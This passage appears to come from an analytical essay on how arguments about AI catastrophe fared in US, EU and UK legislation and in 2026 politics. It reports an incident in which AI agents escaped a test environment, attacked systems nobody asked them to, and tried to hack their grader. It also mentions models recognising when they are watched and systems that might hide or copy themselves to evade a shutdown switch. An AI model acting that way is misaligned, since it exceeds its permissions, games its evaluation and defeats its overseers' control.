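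Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. They dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to Bullock, the transparency rules are now substantially the same as California's, though a New York agency has some power to make further rules. The law takes effect in January 2027.

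In both states, legislators passed a strong bill and the governor objected. Governors may give more weight than legislators to the risk that an industry will leave the state, or they may be easier to lobby, since a company has to persuade only one person.

Illinois passed a third law in 2026 that also requires independent audits, a requirement California had dropped the year before. This supports the view that a weak law can be a first step. Once large developers had to publish safety plans in California, an Illinois legislator could present audits as a way to check those plans, instead of asking for a new system.

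### Europe, Britain and the summits

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 mainly regulated uses of AI such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament also pushed for rules for general-purpose models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers, but the final Act kept binding rules.

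The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that comes from the most capable models, could spread widely and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists four risks that developers should always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

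The European Union added rules on catastrophic risk to a bill about consumer safety and fundamental rights. That probably made those rules easier to pass, because a member of Parliament who cared mostly about biased hiring software had good reason to vote for the whole Act.

The duties for systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The difference is probably because the high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses and depend on technical standards that were late, while only a few developers train models with systemic risk. How people argued for each set of rules probably had little to do with it.

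The British government accepted the existential-risk argument early but still has not passed a law. In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that humanity might, in an extreme case, lose control of AI completely, but he said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

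Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and the new government repeated the promise that July. It then delayed the bill several times, amid worries about growth and annoying the United States. Britain still had no such law by December 2026, although its AI Security Institute, which Sunak founded, was testing frontier models.

Later summits moved away from the subject. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The next one, in New Delhi in 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. But SB 53 turned much of the Seoul promise into a legal duty.

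### Laws about deepfakes and chatbots

Bills justified by present harms have sometimes passed much more easily. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenage girls whose classmates had made deepfakes of them campaigned for the bill, as did Melania Trump. It passed the House 409 to 2, despite warnings from free-speech groups that people would use it to take down lawful material.

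In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that users are talking to a machine, have a plan for responding to talk of suicide, and remind children every three hours to take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

But on the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill with the same purpose. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it might end up banning useful tools for minors altogether.

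Together with Wiener's bills, this makes a useful comparison, because one governor decided all four cases within about a year.

| | Strict duties | Lighter duties |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047: vetoed | SB 53: signed |
| Harm to children | AB 1064: vetoed | SB 243: signed |

Newsom vetoed the strict bills and signed the lighter ones, and the reason given for a bill did not predict his decision. Four bills are too few to establish a rule, and knowing the outcomes partly shapes the judgement of which bills were strict. But the pattern counts against the idea that campaigners could get strong rules past Newsom just by talking about children.

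### The vote against the moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The House included the moratorium in a large tax and spending bill, and the Senate's version pressured states by tying it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places that vote at the start of a series of federal proposals on AI.

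Fear of catastrophe did not create that majority. The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, home of much of the country music industry. She had briefly accepted a five-year compromise with exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, but withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak to stop technology companies from exploiting children, creators and conservatives.

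Outside the Senate, 17 Republican governors defended the right of states to make their own laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, along with unions, musicians and child-safety groups. AI safety groups also lobbied against it, and a few politicians raised a similar concern, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. But most of the public arguments were about children, artists and states' rights.

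The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates how many senators wanted strict AI laws. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the moratorium was likely to lose, and almost nobody wanted to be on record defending it. Even its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

The coalition that defeated the moratorium was concerned about other things, but the vote still helped people who worry about catastrophic risk. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. Under the moratorium, a state that enforced such a law could have lost broadband money, so California might not have passed it.

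### The federal bills of 2026

The main federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026 they published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety rules for frontier models with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Bullock reports that Trahan decided to work on it after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

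Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's three tiers of requirements. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit. Those that had spent $10 billion would need continuing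 assessment by a federally licensed evaluator. The upper tiers also have revenue thresholds.

The bill goes well beyond SB 53. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A full finding would allow a renewable 90-day stop.

Someone whose main concern is extinction would worry about some of the details. Evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is fairly simple for ordinary disasters. If a model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million, and the model could pass if its expected benefits are larger. For extinction, the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.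 A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which hardly any benefit could outweigh, but a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training requires less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge this problem and say that new legislation may be necessary.

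The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cited catastrophic risk to justify the bill, but also innovation, competition with other countries and the need for one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes all six sponsors, none of whom mentions extinction. The strongest statements followed OpenAI's disclosure, that same week, that a model had escaped its test environment. Erin Houchin, a Republican, said incidents like this should not stay secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called it "a four-alarm fire".

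The main objection to the FRONTIER Act was that it would preempt state laws. It would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic risk, but not state laws that protect children. One reason for the difference is that the Act would replace the catastrophic-risk laws with similar federal rules. Another is that child-protection laws have many more defenders, as the vote on the moratorium had shown.

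Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached the floor.

Democrats meanwhile offered alternatives on very different grounds. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for constant oversight of frontier models, a jobs programme from Senator Ruben Gallego, and a planned bill from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs with an emergency switch for shutting models down. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence was the most drastic, and more than two-thirds of voters agreed with it in a poll reported by Common Dreams. Hashim and Irwin expected none of these bills to pass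 in 2026.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Stated ground | Main duties | Main objection | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Mass casualties or major damage | Safety plan, audits, shutdown, no release of very dangerous models | Regulates size, not use | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | Published plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Rules should be national | In force |
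| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic risk | Similar to SB 53 after cuts | Original version too strict | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Harm to health, safety, rights or society | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Would hold back European developers | In force |
| Promised British bill | Safety of the most powerful models | Binding rules, never settled | Growth and relations with the US | Not passed |
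| Take It Down Act (US) | Intimate deepfakes | Removal within 48 hours, criminal penalties | Free speech | In force |
| SB 243 (California) | Suicide and harm to children | Disclosure, suicide plans, reminders | Too weak, for some child-safety groups | In force |
| AB 1064 (California) | Harm to children | Strict limits on companion chatbots for minors | Might ban useful tools | Vetoed in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Catastrophic risk | Plans, audits, licensed evaluators, emergency orders | Overrides state laws | Not passed |

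The Take It Down Act received 409 votes and SB 1047 was vetoed, but the two bills differed in almost everything besides the kind of harm they addressed, so their outcomes don't show that present harms are the better argument. The Take It Down Act cost AI developers very little, had the first lady's support, and concerned victims who could testify. SB 1047 would have imposed new costs on some of the richest companies in the governor's state, which lobbied against it.

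The timing also differed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Mythos and before any model was widely reported to have escaped. He might have signed the same bill in August 2026. To isolate the effect of the argument, someone would have to give similar legislatures the same bill with different justifications.

Looking only at famous bills can also mislead. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills that legislators in 48 states introduced in 2026. Most bills fail without anyone outside the legislature noticing, and many of those must have been about chatbots, deepfakes or jobs. A fair comparison would need the success rate of all bills of each kind.

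### What legislators respond to

An experiment can avoid some of these problems. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received one of six versions at random. The emails told a story, gave expert information, or only described the think tank. Each of these three types had two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as an ethical matter.

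The researchers then recorded who clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one. Stories increased engagement by 34% over the plain description, and expert information by 28%, a difference too small to show that either was better. The emails about ethical issues did as well as those about economic ones. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

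These are relative increases. If 10 in 100 offices had responded to the plain description, a 34% increase would bring that to between 13 and 14. A click also doesn't show how a legislator would vote. Most importantly, the emails went out in late 2021 and none was about existential risk. The experiment shows that a story about a present harm can get a legislator's attention, but not that a story about extinction would do worse. Nobody seems to have compared the two on legislators.

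*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines what happens after legislators start paying attention to AI. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and follows AI bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters argued instead that nobody could see how it worked. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill then passed unanimously. In Colorado, a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

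Jacobson and colleagues conclude that both parties are more likely to cooperate when AI seems to create a new problem than when it worsens one they already fight about. That could favour arguments from catastrophic risk, since neither party had a settled position on machines escaping control. But even if the parties agree on the problem, they may disagree about the remedy. In the survey, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to something looser. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

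Local officials' support for regulation grew quickly around the time the extinction argument became famous. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

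The second survey began just after the open letter calling for a pause, and the extinction statement came out while it was under way. But ChatGPT had also appeared between the two surveys, and officials may simply have tried it. The harms most officials expected were familiar ones. Hatz and colleagues report that in 2022 and 2023 combined, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. They also found that 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, compared with 72% for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair.

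Members of Congress seem to have had similar priorities until recently. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 review, used AI models to search for and score every member's public statements. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. The review found that roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously, and some of them worried mainly about losing a race to China. The method is crude because an AI model can misread a statement and politicians do not say everything they think.

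*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that even at a private meeting in 2026, members raised worries as varied as sexual deepfakes, sensitive government data, energy use, and military AI that might refuse orders on moral grounds.

National security specialists may be more receptive. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, more than half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was already at or above the level they would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the respondents were not typical officials, since nearly all had worked on AI policy in some way and 17% had experience in Congress. But people like these advise the committees that write such laws.

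### Who put catastrophe on the agenda?

The existential-risk argument may have mattered most before any votes, by getting legislators to consider catastrophic risk at all. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the bill's sponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, makes the same claim. The sponsors had an obvious reason to find something good in a defeat, but later events support them, since the veto led to the expert group, whose report led to SB 53.

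Other legislatures then copied SB 53. Bullock found that some of the transparency rules in the draft Great American AI Act matched California's almost word for word. The FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. When Mythos frightened Congress in 2026, members already had a policy that people worried about extinction had spent two years helping to write.

Ideas that once seemed extreme have also gained support. In 2024, one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047 was its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. In October 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

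Events could explain much of this. Guthrie spoke after a model had escaped, and Trahan acted because of Mythos. Security officials would probably have wanted rules on AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The clauses on loss of control are harder to explain that way. A law motivated only by fear of terrorists and hackers would have had little reason to mention a model evading its own developer. California included such a clause in 2025, when there had been no such incident outside tests to point to, and the European code of practice did so the same year. Campaigners who warned of extinction had argued for it most persistently. Since July 2026, a legislator who thinks the extinction risk is nonsense has been able to support the same clause because of what happened at OpenAI.

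## Does the argument provoke a political backlash?

After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed rules for the most powerful AI. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies cited the same incident when they called for slower development, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. It is hard to tell whether Trump and his allies objected to the warning, the policy proposed with it, or the companies behind it.

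### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day Senator Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to ban superintelligence, which he put forward later that month.

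Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the OpenAI incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers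 to take over the entire internet, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Humanity could survive such a catastrophe, though Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful. The essay's opening case for slowing down is therefore milder than Coxon's posts, and much milder than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Amodei also explains why he supports a slowdown now but saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The models of that time had little ability to act on their own or deceive people, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could do both, and he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

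### What each of them asked for

Amodei proposed three steps and stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the team could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Regulators already place supervisors inside some banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

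The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third step was for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

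Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both backed the essay on the day it came out, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the companies needed to slow down and said they would need the American government's help with international coordination. He later added that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be.

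Some people who fear extinction thought this was far too little. Hashim and colleagues quote Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who warned that pacing would not limit the long-term risk enough. Selsam argued that models were becoming good at recognising when people were watching them, so tests could no longer show how they would behave unobserved, and more time for testing would not help much.

### Trump, Sacks and Vance reply

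Trump responded in a series of social media posts on Monday 14 September, calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and all the other bad things people predicted a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes his claim that only China was happy about the conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers".

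Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes how Trump made the dispute partisan. Trump listed fears about AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stirring up panic. That day he also called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was giving an interview on stage, and assured an audience of thousands over the loudspeaker that the robots would not be taking over.

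David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological manipulation campaign, tied to the coming election. He was more careful when he answered Amodei and Altman directly, writing that he supported slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they kept going and demanded regulation anyway, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture or were trying to influence the election.

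Vice-President JD Vance accepted more of the warning. He told reporters on 14 September that there were "obviously risks" and that the administration was concerned about them. But he found it strange that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and thought their request might be "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. He was open to regulation if Congress and the White House could agree on it and the United States stayed ahead of China.

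Vance then compared the companies to the maker of Frankenstein's monster (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 16 September 2026). He said that if they were building such a thing, "number one, you should stop".

### Rejecting the danger or rejecting the remedy

Of the three, only Trump denied the danger outright. But he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bad things are imaginary and a strong president is all the control AI needs. The government had temporarily barred one of Anthropic's most advanced models that summer.

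Vance's advice, taken literally, was stricter than Amodei's, since Amodei wanted companies to slow down and Vance told them to stop. Sacks also left open the possibility that unreleased models were dangerous. Both Vance and Sacks resisted the idea that the companies' fears obliged the government to give them the rules they wanted.

Their alternative was for the companies to restrain themselves, which leaves the problem of rivals that don't slow down. A voluntary agreement among all the leading American companies could solve part of that problem, but the companies would need to know that it was legal and that nobody was cheating. It would not bind Chinese companies.

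Sacks still had a point, because the only step Anthropic took on its own was to let in evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down. OpenAI's conduct was also mixed. On 29 September, Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. The same day, it launched a range of products designed to let AI act more independently, and it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion.

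Trump and Sacks also gave conflicting accounts of the companies' motives. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks suspected that the companies wanted regulation because it would protect them. A rule is unlikely to both bankrupt the large companies and give them control of the market.

Little evidence supports the charge that the episode was staged. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The suspicion is understandable because Coxon resigned two months before an election. But he also left two months before he would have become entitled to Anthropic shares, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. And Anthropic was about to go public, so it would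 have had little reason to arrange for a senior researcher to say that it had no plan.

### From "hoax" to a voluntary pact

Hashim and colleagues name two Republicans in close Senate races who departed from Trump's line. Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks. Mike Rogers, a candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI", which is almost exactly what Amodei had written. In Colorado, a political committee that Trump funded was attacking a Democrat for supporting data centres, even though Trump was calling opposition to them a conspiracy.

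Democrats did not simply take the opposite side either, and most of their campaigns kept focusing on the cost of living. Barack Obama wrote that AI's potential impact was not overhyped and that voluntary standards from a handful of companies would not be enough. He and Sanders urged their party to give AI more attention, and Steve Bannon made a similar appeal on the right.

On 29 September, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to protect against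 AI getting into computer systems unintentionally, which is roughly what had happened at OpenAI. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The accord adopted part of Amodei's first step, but not the law he had asked for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. This is awkward for campaigners. Two weeks of public alarm had moved the president from denying the problem to asking companies to check for it, but he could now answer any demand for a law by pointing to the accord.

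That day Trump also signed an order telling the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Campaigners had for years used nearly the same term, "superintelligence", for what they wanted to ban. A poll asking Americans whether they support "super intelligence" may now measure their opinion of something different, such as a chatbot on a government website.

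On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its first stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, followed by protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It has four members, led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (Gulf News, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). Its duties include coordinating between consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*). The group could eventually propose safety rules, but Trump's announcement did not require it to.

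### The kill switch

In Congress, one proposal based on the fear of losing control of AI kept its Republican support. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

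The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Officials could then order the company to shut the model down if it endangered human life or the economy.

Brett Guthrie, the Republican committee chairman, backed a kill switch in October, after Trump had already called the danger a hoax. Guthrie had little to lose, because a switch that is never used costs a company almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to slow down in the meantime. But it might fail in exactly the case that worries people who fear extinction, in which a system hides what it is doing or copies itself elsewhere before anyone presses the button.

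Lieu became chairman of the House Democratic caucus after the November election. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the newly elected members took their seats in January. The bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Did voters split along party lines?

Trump was taking the less popular side. Hashim and colleagues cite a September poll in which 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". They also report that 60% of people thought the United States should "slow down AI development to make sure it is safe", even if China got ahead. They do not name the pollster or sponsor, or give the other answers people could choose. Those answers matter because more people will probably say executives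 are telling the truth if the alternative is that they are lying than if it is that they are exaggerating.

The result about executives is still surprising, because the conservative focus groups that Engagious ran in July were unconvinced by executives' warnings. The OpenAI incident may have made the warnings easier to believe since then, or people may find executives more believable when they ask for limits on their own companies. The poll did not cover whether people who believe executives' warnings would also trust them to write the rules.

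The two majorities also need not be the same people. If 60% believe the executives and 60% want a slowdown, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Some people may think the executives are exaggerating but want a slowdown to protect jobs.

Overall support of 60% for slowing down AI also doesn't show that both parties agree. If half of voters lean Democratic and half lean Republican, that total could come from 60% of each group, or from every Democratic-leaning voter and only 20% of Republican-leaning voters. Telling these cases apart requires a breakdown by party.

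In Quinnipiac's poll from later in September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which rules out the most extreme split. If we again assume two equal halves, at least 46% of the Republican side must have been concerned, even if everyone on the Democratic side was. Trump's posts had therefore not persuaded most people, or nearly all of his own side, that there was nothing to worry about.

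Polls that do separate the parties give mixed results. In the Politico poll, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to think it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. But Politico published that poll two days after Trump's posts, and many respondents had probably answered before seeing the posts. In YouGov's September poll, far more Democrats than Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

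This gap probably began to open well before September. YouGov found that liberals grew more concerned about AI ending humanity between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. If conservatives were copying hostile leaders, their concern might have fallen, but those leaders may instead have kept it from rising as much as liberals' did. Liberals may have become more worried partly because they saw the technology industry move closer to Trump.

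Leaders were more divided than voters, but not neatly by party, since Moran, Guthrie, Rogers and Bannon all took the danger seriously. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, doubts that Vance's scepticism about AI is sincere, and sees it as a model for Republicans who want to move on from Trump. If Galbraith is right, Republican politicians expect sounding worried about AI to help them in future elections. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent, because American voters gradually divided over it after their leaders did. To tell whether the same is happening with AI, pollsters would have to repeat the same question over time and see whether Republicans become less worried while Democrats do not.

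### The earlier turn against "doomers"

Long before Coxon resigned, officials had turned against "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. The shift was clearest at the Paris summit in February 2025. Governments had met at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, but in Paris President Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and Vance told the other leaders that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

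Vance also made an early version of his Trojan horse argument, saying that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which about 60 other countries signed. Britain said this was partly because the declaration did too little on national security, so the two countries may have refused for different reasons.

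Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test advanced models, so their work changed less than the new names imply. In August 2025, Sacks said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because some forecasts had predicted that one company would race far ahead of the others and none had.

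Overuse of the extinction argument may explain this turn. Leaders had heard alarming predictions in 2023, and by early 2025 nothing comparable had happened. But there were other reasons. Trump had just returned to office and revoked President Biden's order on AI, DeepSeek's new model had raised fears of Chinese competition, and European leaders were worried about slow growth. Vance's speech also attacked European rules on privacy and online content, which are unrelated to extinction.

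In September 2026, Vance was as suspicious of large companies that ask for regulation as he had been in Paris 19 months earlier. But he was now telling companies to stop if they were building something dangerous, whereas in Paris he had not wanted to talk about safety.

### Was it the framing, the policy or the messenger?

The framing caused the backlash only if Trump and his advisers would have reacted more mildly to the same people asking for the same policy without mentioning catastrophe. There are reasons to doubt that they would have. Trump's administration had opposed AI regulation since it took office, including Biden's order, which also covered present harms. The ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would also have affected laws about children and artists.

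Trump's complaint about a conspiracy also covered opponents of data centres, whose worries are mostly local. His argument that a slowdown would help China applies whatever the reason for slowing down. Shares fell on the morning of his posts on the prospect of fewer data centres. Basu describes a booming stock market and huge construction projects as part of AI's appeal to Trump, so Trump would probably also have resisted a slowdown meant to protect jobs.

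The framing may still have affected the tone, because a robot takeover is much easier to joke about than a teenager's suicide. The argument could also provoke a backlash indirectly, by committing its supporters to drastic policies that powerful people would oppose whatever the justification.

The backlash may also be a reaction to the messenger. Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration, and the Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk. But Altman's support for the essay did not soften the response, even though he had met Trump at the Republican convention only the week before. The problem may be any executive who asks for rules while selling the product. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was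 winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf wants more regulation, so this objection cannot come from hostility to the policy.

The kill switch proposal comes closest to testing whether the argument itself provokes a backlash. Its supporters warned of the same danger as Amodei, a system acting outside its developer's control, but they were members of Congress and their proposal was inexpensive. It attracted Republican support both before and after Trump's posts. A warning about loss of control is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself to turn Republicans against a bill. However, the proposal differed from Amodei's plan in both policy and messenger, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

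An experiment could separate the effects of the argument, the policy and the messenger. Researchers could send each Republican legislative staffer one of eight versions of a proposal, varying the argument (a system escaping control or criminals attacking banks), the policy (a slowdown or independent testing) and the messenger (the head of an AI company or a retired general). If staff were much more hostile to the versions that mentioned loss of control, regardless of policy and messenger, campaigners would have good reason to blame that argument. The experiment could not predict how one president would react, especially one who regards the AI boom as his own achievement.

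## Did the argument matter in the 2026 US midterm elections?

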